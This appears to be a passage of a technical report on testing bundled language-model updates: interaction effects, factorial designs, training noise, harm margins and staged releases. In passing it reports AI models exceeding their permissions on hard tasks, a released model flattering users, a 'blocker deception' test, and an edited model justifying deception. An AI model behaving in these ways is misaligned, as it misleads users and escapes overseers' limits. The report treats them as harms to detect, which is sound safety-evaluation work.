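Microsoft's analysis was also less able to detect small interactions. It used a single day's data, and an estimate of an interaction is twice as noisy as an estimate of the main effect from the same users. The company acknowledges that it could have missed a change whose effect was 10% in one group and 11% in the other. It argues that most of its tests are run to decide whether to ship a feature, and that such a difference would rarely change the decision. The result is therefore good evidence that large interactions were rare in those products, but it does not show how common small ones were.

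The higher figure is open to a more serious doubt because Abbasi and colleagues recorded whether a user had experienced another treatment during the session, not which group the user had been in. Users who see a new checkout page have usually already decided to buy something. If a new search feature affects these users differently, the analysis could show an interaction between the two even if the design of the checkout page made no difference. The researchers controlled for users' characteristics, but these may not fully capture an intention to buy.

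A treatment can also change which other tests people encounter. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes two notification tests at LinkedIn. The second test reached 4% of users in the first test's control group and 21% of those in its treatment group. Exposure to the two tests was correlated even though LinkedIn had assigned users to them independently.

In simulations by Abbasi and colleagues, the ordinary A/B result agreed with the adjusted one when the treatments were independent, even with strong interactions. The two diverged only when the researchers introduced correlations of up to 0.3 between treatments. The simulated interactions were positive as often as negative, so they would tend to cancel out in the independent case. Real interactions that mostly had the same sign could shift the ordinary result without any correlation.

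The studies also had different aims. Microsoft wanted to know whether interactions would mislead people deciding what to ship. Abbasi and colleagues wanted the effect of each treatment in isolation, which scientists usually need when they use company experiments to test a theory. In 68% of their experiments, the ordinary result was positive but the adjusted effect was negative or indistinguishable from zero. They nevertheless expect the consequences to be milder for business than for science. That is hard to reconcile with so many gains disappearing after adjustment, unless the company was going to launch the other treatments too. The effect in isolation is the right number for a launch decision only if the company launches none of the other treatments it was testing.

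### A result that matches no version

A case from LinkedIn shows what can go wrong when a company does want to launch several changes. A team ran two tests on a page where people could start buying a subscription. One compared five versions of the wording and other content in part of the page, and the other compared the existing layout with two redesigns. Of the several million people who took part, 58.5% encountered both tests, while 32.3% encountered only the layout test because they never reached the part with the new content.

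| Comparison | Difference in the conversion metric |
|---|---|
| Best redesign, averaged over the content test | +26.2% |
| Best content, averaged over the layout test | +36.9% |
| Best redesign with the existing content | +48.6% |
| Best content with the existing layout | +62.3% |
| Best redesign and best content together | +96.0% |

The ordinary A/B report gave only the first two figures. Hosseini obtained the others by grouping people by which tests they had encountered. To estimate the effect of launching both changes, he took the people who had encountered both tests and compared those who received both changes with those who received neither. For people who had encountered only one test, he compared its new and old versions. He then averaged the differences, weighting each group by its size. The method does not require teams to coordinate their tests in advance, but it assumes that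 one test's treatment does not change who encounters the other, which was false in the notification example.

The 26.2% gain is an average across the different content that users saw during the test. After launch, everyone who reaches that part of the page will see the same content, so the actual gain would match the average only by coincidence. If LinkedIn keeps the existing content, the redesign raises the metric by 48.6%. If it also launches the best new content, the redesign raises the metric from 162.3% to 196.0% of its original level, a gain of 20.8%. Splitting users in different proportions in the content test would also have changed the average, even with the same redesign.

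Adding the two individual effects predicts a gain of 110.9%, so the interaction is −14.9 points on the published scale. Hosseini transformed the metric before publication to keep the real numbers confidential. The transformation preserves the order of the versions, but the interaction could be quite different in size on the original scale.

In the LinkedIn case, a team using the ordinary reports would have made the right choice despite the interaction, because the redesign and content that won their separate tests were also the best combination. This contradicts Hosseini's claim that separate analysis could not have reached this decision. The team would have underestimated the gain, though, because multiplying the two averaged gains gives +72.8%, while the actual gain was +96.0%. In a simulation Hosseini also ran, however, separate analysis and testing one change after the other both recommend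 the worst combination.

LinkedIn teams have since used the method hundreds of times. In an audit of about 50 of these analyses, Hosseini found that 80–85% had changed or informed a decision. Teams request an analysis when they already suspect a problem or need to choose a combination, so this share cannot be generalised to all pairs of tests. Hosseini thinks most interactions are small and that screening every pair may not be worthwhile.

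One of his cases involved three machine-learning models that ran at the same time for almost the same users, although they were separate systems. The standard reports gave the models equal credit for the results, but the joint analysis showed that one was mainly responsible, with a twofold difference in credit.

### Whether these results carry over to models

None of these studies tested an update to a language model. A developer who concludes from them that bundling model changes is safe is assuming that model changes interact as little as most website changes do.

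A new search ranking and a new button colour usually run in different pieces of code and affect different parts of the page. Training changes, by contrast, all act on the same weights and affect the same output, the text of the reply. Two reward signals developed by different teams can both influence every sentence. They can also affect each other during training even if they reward unrelated things, as in the earlier example, where the headings signal weakened the penalty for flattery.

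The closest comparison from product testing is therefore a pair of changes to the same item. Abbasi and colleagues quote two examples from LinkedIn staff. In one, the company tested whether to show a news module on its homepage while also testing how many stories the module should contain. In the other, two tests improved email subject lines and competed with each other, so each would have shown a larger gain if run on separate users.

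The rates from Microsoft and the online shop give very different estimates for a bundle of changes, and neither is a usable forecast for a model update. A bundle of five changes contains ten pairs. At the rate in Microsoft's fourth product, a developer who checked those pairs on 100 metrics would detect about one interaction in every 50 bundles. At the shop's rate, the developer would find about two interactions per bundle on a single metric. Changes that affect the same replies resemble the shop's heavily overlapping treatments more than they resemble an average pair at Microsoft, but the shop's rate may itself be an overestimate.

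Testing a bundle also gives the developer less information than running two overlapping tests. When users receive either the old model or the full bundle, the test provides data for only two of the four cells, Y00 and Y11. With five changes, it covers two of 32. The comparison measures the total effect, including any interaction, but cannot separate the interaction from the individual effects. Earlier tests of single changes can fill some of the missing cells, but only if they used the same starting model, the same measure and similar prompts or users.

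Product tests on a busy website have the further advantage of trying each change in many combinations, because it runs alongside hundreds of others. If a change does harm whenever one common change is present, its average result will suffer, and the team may drop it without learning why. When a developer trains a reward signal into one model and compares that model with the previous one, the signal has been tested in only one combination.

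Memory and system prompt edits need no retraining, so a developer can switch each one on or off independently for each user, as a website would, and test all four combinations of two such edits with one model.

Microsoft's count also includes only interactions on metrics its products track. The same search at an AI company could miss a harmful interaction entirely. For example, if two of the changes in OpenAI's HH had together increased flattery, and users had liked it, analysts looking at ratings and return visits would have found either no interaction or one that looked beneficial.

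Bundling is easier to defend when the changes are narrow. One update might combine extra training examples for a rarely used programming language with a correction to how the model formats dates. If each change alters 2% of replies and the two sets of replies are unrelated, the changes overlap in only 1 reply in 2,500, so even a strong interaction would affect few users. The broader changes described earlier, such as the mixture of four harmful datasets, did not always interact strongly either. For narrow changes, Microsoft's result is a reasonable starting point.

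However, a change with a narrow purpose can have broad effects. The old bird names that Clarke and colleagues used seem about as narrow as training data can be, but in the right mixture they changed replies that had nothing to do with birds. Before treating two changes as separate, a developer should compare the old and new models' replies to a wide range of prompts and count how many replies each change affects.

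Microsoft's argument that small interactions seldom alter a decision also applies to many model updates. If a change adds ten points to a coding score alone and nine in the bundle, the developer will ship it either way. The argument is weaker for a harm that has to stay below a limit. Suppose the developer predicts from each change's separate effect that the bundled model will flatter users in 4.5% of replies, and the limit is 5%. An interaction that adds one percentage point would block the release. A serious harm can also occur mostly in a small share of conversations, such as those with people in distress, and barely change the average for all users.

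Microsoft advises other companies to count the interactions in their own experiments instead of relying on its result. An AI developer that has kept the single-change models from its past updates could do the same. Twenty updates would be far too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 50,000, but enough to detect a rate closer to one in five.

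## Choosing which combinations to train and test

Developers can use a count of past interactions to estimate how often to expect one, but they still have to choose which versions to train for the next update. The number of possible versions doubles with every change, so three changes make eight versions, five make 32 and ten make 1,024. Most teams can train only a few of these, and their choice determines which interactions they can find.

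### Four plans for three changes

In an earlier example, three changes each added 1.2 percentage points to the share of responses that flatter, and A and B together added another 3.4. These are the results for all eight versions:

| Old model | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 9.0% |

A developer sees only the results for the versions it trains. Four plans are common:

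| Plan | Versions | Can estimate | Cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singles and bundle | Old, A, B, C, ABC | Each effect alone, and whether these add up to the bundle's effect | Which pair interacts |
| Leave-one-out | Old, AB, AC, BC, ABC | Each change's effect when the other two are present | Any effect alone, or which pair interacts |
| Full factorial | All eight | Every main effect and every interaction | Nothing is missing, apart from noise |
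| Half fraction | A, B, C, ABC | Main effects, if no pair interacts | Whether an apparent main effect is really an interaction |

The singles-and-bundle plan is closest to what OpenAI described, with separate tests followed by an evaluation of the combined model. It allows one check for interactions, which subtracts the three effects alone from the bundle's total effect:

D = Y_ABC − Y_A − Y_B − Y_C + 2Y_0

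In the example, D is 9.0 − 9.6 + 4.0 = 3.4 points, so the effects of the changes are not additive. D combines the interactions of all three pairs with the *three-way interaction*, the amount by which one pair's interaction changes when the third change is present. D would also be 3.4 if the interaction were between B and C instead of A and B. A value of zero could mean that nothing interacts, or that a harmful interaction and a helpful one cancel out.

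D is also noisy. Suppose repeated training runs of the same version give scores with a standard deviation of one point. The variances of independent errors add, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient in the formula. The standard error of D is therefore √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2²) = √8, or 2.8 points, so an interaction of 3.4 points is hard to tell from chance. The old model contributes half of the variance because its score is multiplied by 2. Training the old recipe a second time and averaging the two scores would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points.

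The leave-one-out plan shows how the score would change if the developer dropped one of the changes. In the example, the reductions from removing A, B and C separately add up to 10.4 points, while the whole update added only 7.0, because the reductions for A and B both include the interaction between them. The plan has its own check for interactions, 2Y_ABC − Y_AB − Y_AC − Y_BC + Y_0, with the same standard error of 2.8 points.

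*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) tested all four combinations of two feedback channels, one for stored facts and one for stored skills, in an agent that learns from completed tasks. Compared with using neither channel, the facts channel alone raised the success rate by 0.67 points, the skills channel alone lowered it by 2.50, and the two together raised it by 3.50. A team that tested each channel only on its own would have rejected the skills channel, although the agent did best with both.

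The interaction is 5.33 points. Each success rate is out of 600, so if the results were independent, the standard error would be about 4 points and chance could explain the interaction. Still, the pattern shows what testing each change separately can miss. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) calls a similar pattern *activation*, in which two aids to an agent clear a fixed threshold for improvement together but neither does alone. Its researchers found both helpful and harmful interactions, but only in a minority of the cases they compared.

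A full factorial measures the interaction of A and B twice, once without C and once with it, and averages the two:

I_AB = ½[(Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y_0) + (Y_ABC − Y_AC − Y_BC + Y_C)]

Each of the eight scores has a coefficient of one half, so the standard error is ½√8, or 1.4 points. This plan requires three more models than the singles-and-bundle plan, but it halves the standard error and lets the developer identify which pair is responsible. In the example, the expected estimate is 3.4 points for the pair A and B and zero for the other two pairs.

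### What a half fraction confuses

The half fraction trains A, B, C and ABC, and estimates each main effect by comparing two averages. For C, the comparison is

½(Y_C + Y_ABC) − ½(Y_A + Y_B) = 6.1 − 3.2 = 2.9 points

C actually adds 1.2 points whatever else is in the model. The estimate is too high because C is in exactly the versions that have both A and B or neither, so only the average with C includes the harmful pair. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. Two effects produce the same pattern in the chosen versions, so no analysis of those versions can separate them. The half fraction always adds half of the AB interaction to the main effect of C, and half of the BC interaction to the main effect of A. In the example, all three changes appear equally harmful, at 2.9 points each.

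The choice of scale affects how much aliasing biases the estimates. In the earlier example of three changes that each add 0.9 to the log-odds of flattery, the half fraction gives an estimated main effect of 9.3 percentage points for each change, but the true figure is 6.9. If the analyst converts the four results to log-odds first, the estimate is exactly 0.9, because the changes don't interact on that scale.

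With only three changes, a half fraction saves no training over the singles-and-bundle plan. Both need the same four new models, and the singles-and-bundle plan adds only the old model, which the developer already has. It makes sense to start with that plan and train AB, AC and BC later if D is large or the bundle fails. Together with the earlier runs, those three complete the full factorial.

### Updates with more than three changes

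Fractional factorial designs become more useful as updates combine more changes. With five changes, the singles-and-bundle plan needs seven models, but its check for interactions multiplies the old model's score by four, which raises the standard error to 4.7 points. Half of the full factorial requires 16 models and can estimate each of the ten pairwise interactions with a standard error of 1.0 point.

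*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* used this design to test five changes. Of the 32 possible combinations, it trained the 16 that contain an odd number of changes, twice each. Under this rule, each main effect is aliased with the interaction among the other four changes, and each pair's interaction is aliased with the interaction among the other three. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review of such designs, calls such a rule the *defining relation*. Developers can use it to list all the aliases before training.

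The study measured *loss*, a prediction error for which lower is better. A new optimiser lowered it by 0.051 on average, and replacing some attention layers with another type lowered it by 0.037. These two changes had the largest estimated interaction. If the three-way alias is negligible, the new layers lowered loss by 0.049 without the optimiser but by only about half as much, 0.024, with it. Using both changes still gave a lower loss than using either alone.

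Another change, a gate on the attention output, lowered loss by 0.019 when added alone to the old model. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it increased loss by 0.002. The study did not identify which other change removed the benefit, and aliasing makes this difficult. The study's estimated main effects and pair interactions predict that adding the gate alone would increase loss by 0.001. This differs from the measured result by about four standard errors, based on the study's estimate of noise. Interactions among three or more changes are a likely explanation, although the old model's loss in this comparison came from a single run. Such interactions would also make the pair estimates less reliable.

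Testing a smaller fraction of the combinations creates more aliases. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested eight of the 16 combinations of four agent components. This kept the main effects separate from the pair interactions, but each pair's interaction was aliased with the interaction between the other two components. The eight did not include the best combination predicted from the main effects, so the researchers tested it as well. If the fraction leaves out the bundle a developer plans to release, the developer should test that bundle too.

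Teams must plan a fractional factorial experiment, which tests only some of the combinations, in advance, whereas LinkedIn's method combines tests that teams have already run. Even with that method, Hosseini recommends analysing only two or three overlapping tests together, because the number of combinations multiplies with each added test. Developers can keep a factorial experiment small by treating several narrow, related changes as one.

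### Why interactions need more data

Suppose an experiment divides N measurements equally among the four versions of a two-by-two test, and each measurement has a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of A is the difference between two averages of N/2 measurements each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 measurements each, so its standard error is

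√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising that ratio to the main effect's level takes 4², or 16, times as much data. Gelman (2018) gives this derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. He calculates that an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large, and that statistically significant estimates of that interaction are, on average, more than three times the true value.

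The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction. In a 2023 post with the same title, Gelman explains that it applies when, for example, a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in the other. With effects of 10 and 30, detecting the interaction takes only four times the sample needed for the main effect, and with 0 and 40 it takes no larger a sample. According to *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a medical trial needs 664 people to detect an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations, but 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

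For model updates, this means that the most dangerous interactions can be found with relatively small experiments. If A improves a score by p points without B and lowers it by q points with B, the main effect is (p − q)/2 and the size of the interaction is p + q. The interaction is therefore more than twice as large as the main effect, which more than makes up for its doubled error. In the reversal shown in the first table of this report, the main effect of A was −1.5 and the interaction was −7, so an experiment large enough to measure the main effect would easily detect the interaction. Mild interactions require larger experiments, but they matter mainly when a harm is already close to its limit.

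Researchers who run factorial experiments often leave interactions out of the analysis. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examines 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen used a model without interactions. When the interactions were added, more than half of the results lost statistical significance. Some of those effects may still be real, because the model with interactions estimates each treatment's effect alone from fewer participants, so it is less precise.

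Muralidharan and colleagues recommend that experimenters interested only in the separate treatments give nobody the combination, which makes the analysis valid and more precise. An AI developer cannot follow this advice because it plans to release the combination.

### Noise from prompts and noise from training

A model's score varies for two reasons. A different sample of prompts or users would have given a different result, and so would another training run with the same recipe, because of random differences in the starting weights or the order of the data. If σ_run is the standard deviation between training runs, σ_prompt the standard deviation between responses, and n the number of prompts, then for one trained model

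variance of the score = σ_run² + σ_prompt²/n

Testing on more prompts reduces only the last term, the prompt error. Suppose a model flatters in 5% of responses and this rate varies by one percentage point between training runs. With 1,000 prompts, the prompt error is 0.7 points and the total error is 1.2. Using 10,000 prompts reduces the total only to 1.0. Training the model a second time and testing both versions on 1,000 prompts each reduces the error of their average to about 0.9.

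Small test sets can make scores unreliable. Verma scored a search agent at 66.7% on about 36 questions and at 55.6% on 500. For scores near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500. Testing every version on the same prompts also helps, because some of the prompt noise cancels out in the comparison.

Published estimates of the variation between runs differ widely:

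- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning on programming tasks gave standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points in a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 in a 7-billion-parameter one.
- *PRIOR* (2026) reports three runs from each of two starting points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation was 0.19 points from one and 1.08 from the other.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports about 4.4 points for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. This was more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested.

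These estimates are rough because most come from only three runs. For the Greek model, the 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The variation also depends on the behaviour. All three Greek runs always reasoned in Greek, but the share of responses without a properly formatted answer ranged from 3% to 41%. How much a coding score varies between runs is therefore a poor guide to how much sycophancy varies.

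Verma's formula for the number of training runs needed to compare two recipes can be extended to interactions. With an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two recipes, or an interaction I in a two-by-two test, the approximate numbers are

runs per recipe = 2.8² × 2σ_run²/Δ²

runs per version = 2.8² × 4σ_run²/I²

Verma's runs varied by about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference would take about 16 runs of each recipe. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 31 runs of each of the four versions, or 125 in total. If runs vary by one point, 12 runs are enough to detect a 3.4-point interaction. Verma also found that a version using 4-bit numbers varied about a third as much between runs as one using 16-bit numbers, which reduced the required runs from 56 to about seven.

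Developers can estimate this noise without repeating every version many times. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* pooled the differences between pairs of runs across combinations, along with five runs of one combination, and found a standard deviation of 0.0036 in loss. An earlier estimate used only one run of each combination and assumed that most effects were zero. It was nearly six times as large, so none of the interactions could have been distinguished from noise. Pooling assumes that every version is equally noisy, which the results in *PRIOR* contradict.

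Noise between training runs matters when a developer wants to know what a change does. To decide whether a particular trained model flatters too much, the developer only needs to test it on enough prompts, because users will get that model and not another one trained the same way.

Interactions with memory or the system prompt avoid much of the training noise as well, since neither needs retraining. The interaction between a training change A and memory M is

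(Y_AM − Y_A) − (Y_M − Y_0)

Each bracket compares two settings of one model, so chance variation that shifts both settings equally cancels out. A developer can train four versions of a model, one for each combination of two training changes, and test each version with memory on and off and with the old and new system prompt. This covers all 16 combinations of the four changes without further training.

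### When full training runs cost too much

A developer that cannot train every combination should start with the pairs most likely to affect the same behaviour. *EvolveNet* (2026) supports this with a mathematical bound for agents built from separate mechanisms. If scores range from 0 to 1, the interaction between two mechanisms is at most twice the share of inputs on which both act. If two mechanisms both act on the same 1% of conversations, their interaction can change the average score by at most 2 percentage points.

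This limit assumes that a mechanism does nothing outside its own inputs, which may not be true of changes to the weights, as Clarke and colleagues' work with bird names showed. Two training changes that affect some of the same replies should be tested together, but changes that affect different replies may still interact.

Changes that share a reward mixture come next, even if they target different behaviours, because normalisation can make one signal weaken another. The earlier check of effective weights can often rule out some of these pairs with little compute. The remaining pairs need training runs, and those that could worsen a harm already close to its limit should go first.

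Instead of training each version from the beginning, researchers can *branch* one run partway through. The branches share their early training, which saves computation and removes some of the noise from the comparison. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained an agent to write research reports, split a single run into one branch with a citation reward and one without, and the two performed about equally well. However, this comparison measures only the reward's effect after the split, so it can miss an effect that developed earlier.

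Developers can also use *proxies*, which are smaller models or shorter runs that stand in for the real one. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, tested individual datasets in short runs that mixed 5 billion tokens of the new data with 5 billion tokens of web text. It compared each result with a run on web text alone. It then combined promising datasets into a full mixture of 100 billion tokens, which it called an *integration test*. It ran five major rounds of these tests throughout development. It also fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains lasted into the next stage of training.

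To choose the proportions of web topics, the team trained many models of only 30 million parameters on different mixtures. They used about five models per topic, which would be about 120 models for 24 topics. They then fitted a regression to predict any mixture's score on each task. When tested with 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen mixture improved the average score but made 13 of 54 tasks slightly worse. When new data arrived later, the team froze the existing mixture and treated it as a single ingredient. This saved many runs, but it would miss any case where the new data changed the best proportions inside the old mixture.

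Proxy tests can be misleading even for a single change. In one of the Olmo 3 team's short tests, 5 billion tokens of rewritten Python code raised a programming score by 5.0 points, while with 12.5 billion tokens the gain was 13.5 points. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on varied examples scored 5% lower than one fine-tuned repeatedly on a smaller set, but 5.94% higher after both went through reinforcement learning.

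Model size matters less in some cases. *Correctness vs Efficiency* compared three ways of filtering the training tests and found the same trade-off at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. With stricter filtering, programs more often exceeded their time or memory limits. But that experiment varied only one setting, and an interaction may be less stable than the effect of a single change. The format and test rewards that Ouyang and colleagues combined seemed to undermine each other in one model and help each other in another.

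For sycophancy, the developer should first check that the proxy shows the behaviour at a similar rate to the full model. If a small model almost never flatters, or nearly always does, two changes could interact strongly in log-odds but barely change the percentage of flattering responses. It also helps to test the proxy on a combination whose full-size result is already known, such as a previous update. An interaction that appears in the proxy is a good reason to run a full-size test of that pair. Even if none appears, the developer still has to test the full-size bundle.

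## Testing the assembled release and deciding whether to ship

After training its chosen changes together at full size, the developer has one candidate to accept or reject. It freezes that build, runs all the offline tests on it, searches for behaviour the tests don't cover, and tries it on a small share of users. If it decides to ship, it releases the model in stages and keeps some users on the old version for comparison.

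### Freezing the build and running the offline tests

A build consists of the weights, the system prompt, the memory system and any filters that run alongside the model. If one of these changes during testing, the earlier results describe a build that will not ship. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a change during an outside assessment of the model's biological risks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and found that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test of screening evasion. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. Updated launch candidates arrived on 6 November, 11 days before the public release.

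The fix was worth making, but it added another change to the bundle. A change that makes a model refuse dangerous biology requests might also make it refuse to help with a student's homework. After a late fix, the developer should rerun the whole suite, not only the test that failed.

The suite should use the settings most people get, along with the production prompt and memory. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys because these account for the vast majority of use. It assessed capabilities at the maximum setting to find the upper limit of what the models could do.

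### Searching for behaviour that no test covers

A fixed test suite only finds problems that somebody thought of in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that doesn't need the problems specified beforehand. It groups a large set of prompts by topic, and the old and new models answer the same prompts. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then reads other answers from that group, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the hypothesis's description of either model. The hypothesis counts as *validated* if these scores separate the two models more than chance would, after the same correction for multiple comparisons that Microsoft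 used.

To check the method, the researchers told one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt a persona and compared it with an unmodified copy, four times for each of 36 personas. In every run, at least one group of prompts about a different trait produced a validated hypothesis describing the planted persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. This was a fairly easy test, because explicitly telling a model to play a character affects a large share of its answers.

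They then examined three real changes to small Llama models. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs, with the number tested in brackets.

| Change | Personality prompts (135) | Text completion (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
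| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Editing the ten facts had the strangest side effects. One fact concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model often brought up Albanian, Belarusian or Soviet politics when asked about something else. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test on the same personality statements compared the probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" and showed almost no change.

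Generating and validating a hypothesis cost about nine cents, so a search with all 200 would cost about $18. At that price, a developer can afford to run one on every candidate. Someone still has to read the results, because a validated hypothesis describes a difference that isn't necessarily harmful. Most of the differences in the reasoning model were improvements.

The search can also miss changes, because its results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The model without knowledge of Harry Potter looked unchanged on the personality prompts and got worse only at completing texts. Pope and colleagues warn that the method may miss rare failures and that it judges single replies rather than whole conversations. The flattery in OpenAI's HH was common and visible in single replies, so a search would probably have found it if its prompts had included people's plans and quarrels.

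A developer can make the prompts more realistic by taking them from actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated deployment that used internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, to forecast misaligned behaviour. For a bundle, it would also make sense to test each validated hypothesis on the single-change models. If a hypothesis holds for the bundle but for none of those models, the behaviour it describes probably came from the combination.

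### How much worse a behaviour may get

Most changes make something slightly worse, so the developer has to decide in advance how much is too much. Statisticians call this limit a *non-inferiority margin*. The new model passes if the developer is reasonably confident that the true increase in a harm is smaller than the margin, which means the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase has to fall below the margin.

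Many release tests instead check whether the new model is significantly worse than the old one, which can give the opposite result. Suppose 2.0% of the old model's test responses contain flattery, compared with 2.5% of the new model's, and the allowed margin is 1 percentage point.

| Responses per model | Upper limit of the increase (95% confidence) | Significantly worse? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
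| 1,000 | 1.6 points | No | Not established |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | Yes | Yes |

A developer who looks only for a significant difference would approve the model with 1,000 responses, though the true increase could be well over a point, and reject it with 10,000, though the increase is almost certainly tolerable. A model is more likely to pass a test for significant harm when the sample is small, since a small enough sample will never produce a significant result. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any increase caused by the new model is within a tolerable margin.

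The drawback is that small tests block good models. If a release has to pass 20 independent measures, and a harmless model has an 80% chance of passing each, the model has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Increasing the chance on each measure to 99% raises its overall chance to 82%, but takes about two and a half times as many responses.

The same rule works in an A/B test. The developer can require a significant improvement on the measure the update was meant to improve, and non-inferiority on every harm. This requires measuring each harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests in April 2025 lacked the right signals for sycophancy, and thumbs-up ratings cannot supply them. A judge model could score a random sample of conversations from both groups, with people checking some of its judgements.

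### One allowance for the whole bundle

A margin that is sensible for a whole release is too large for each change in it. If 2% of the old model's responses contain flattery and the limit is 5%, the release can add at most 3 percentage points. Three changes that each added 3 points would bring the rate to 11%, even if their effects only added up. Each change therefore needs a share of the 3 points, and the shares have to total less than 3 points if the effects add in log-odds.

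| Changes in the bundle | Share of each, if percentages add | Share of each, if log-odds add | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | 270 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 14,600 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 64,000 |

The last column shows roughly how many responses the developer would need from the old and new models for a change with no effect to have an 80% chance of passing the stricter limit. If p is the rate of flattery and M the margin, the formula is

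n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.84)²/M²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of responses needed. For the smallest shares, even unlimited responses would not be enough, because if training runs vary by one percentage point, a single run cannot establish that a recipe adds less than 0.2 points.

Separate limits therefore help reject bad changes early, but the developer has to apply the full allowance to the bundle. It also makes sense to leave some of the allowance unassigned to cover interactions, though this may not be enough. In the earlier example, the interaction between A and B added 3.4 points, more than the whole allowance, so the bundle would have failed even if both changes had been harmless alone.

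Small regressions can also add up from one release to the next, as may have happened with GPT-4o. If the test allows each update to be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates can raise the rate of flattery from 2% to 7% without any of them failing. Testers can limit this by also comparing every candidate with a fixed older version. If they allowed a total rise of 3 points above the 2% version, the fourth update would fail.

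The comparison with the latest release is still necessary because it protects recent gains. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's post introducing the model, reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A successor that did so 20% of the time would be a serious regression from GPT-6 Astra, even though it would be a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol.

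To compare releases against a fixed version, the developer has to be able to run that version years later, because old scores are of little use once the tests or the judge model have changed. For example, the October and November 2026 cards for OpenAI's models each have a section on "blocker deception" that is missing from the September card for GPT-6 Astra. A new test can't show a trend until someone runs it on the older models too.

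### When testers and metrics disagree

OpenAI launched HH despite its testers' doubts because the numbers were good. Blocking a release over any doubt would also be a poor rule, since somebody will find something odd about almost every new model.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural problem, and testers raise doubts about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. An update they doubt then has a 31% chance of being bad. Passing more tests lowers this risk only if those tests could have detected the problem. A 31% risk is too high for a release to millions of people, but the update is still more likely to be good than bad, so abandoning it would be premature.

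The sensible response is to build the missing test. If a new test catches 90% of bad updates and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, and its errors are independent of the testers', an update that passes has a 4.5% chance of being bad. The second half of Pope and colleagues' method could provide such a test quickly. A complaint such as "it validates users in over-the-top language" is already a hypothesis, so a judge model can check whether it distinguishes the candidate's answers from the old model's. Testers can do the same by reading pairs of unlabelled answers. The test should use conversations like those that worried the testers. Running it might delay the launch by a few days.

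### Releasing in stages and keeping a holdback

A staged release limits how many people a missed problem can reach. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. Each stage should last long enough to reveal rare or slow problems. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that affects one conversation in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 conversations and a way to recognise the problem when it occurs. Slow effects, such as growing reliance on the chatbot, will not appear in a two-day stage.

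The developer can measure these with a holdback, which keeps a random group of users on the old version for months after everyone else has the new one. According to GrowthBook, a company that sells software for A/B tests, product teams at Facebook and X withheld all their new features from at most 5% of users for six months. Teams at X then used the following quarter to measure the long-run effect. A 5% holdback gives a margin of error about 2.3 times as wide as an even split of the same users would, but that is still narrow enough for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

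Holdbacks are harder to run for models than for website features. The developer has to keep the old model running, and the users who stay on it miss the benefits of the new one, including any safety improvements. If the old model has a dangerous flaw, those users should get the fix, even though this spoils part of the comparison. Their stored memories should also be kept separate from the new model's, because notes written by the new model could change how the old one behaves.

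### Why the whole gains less than its parts

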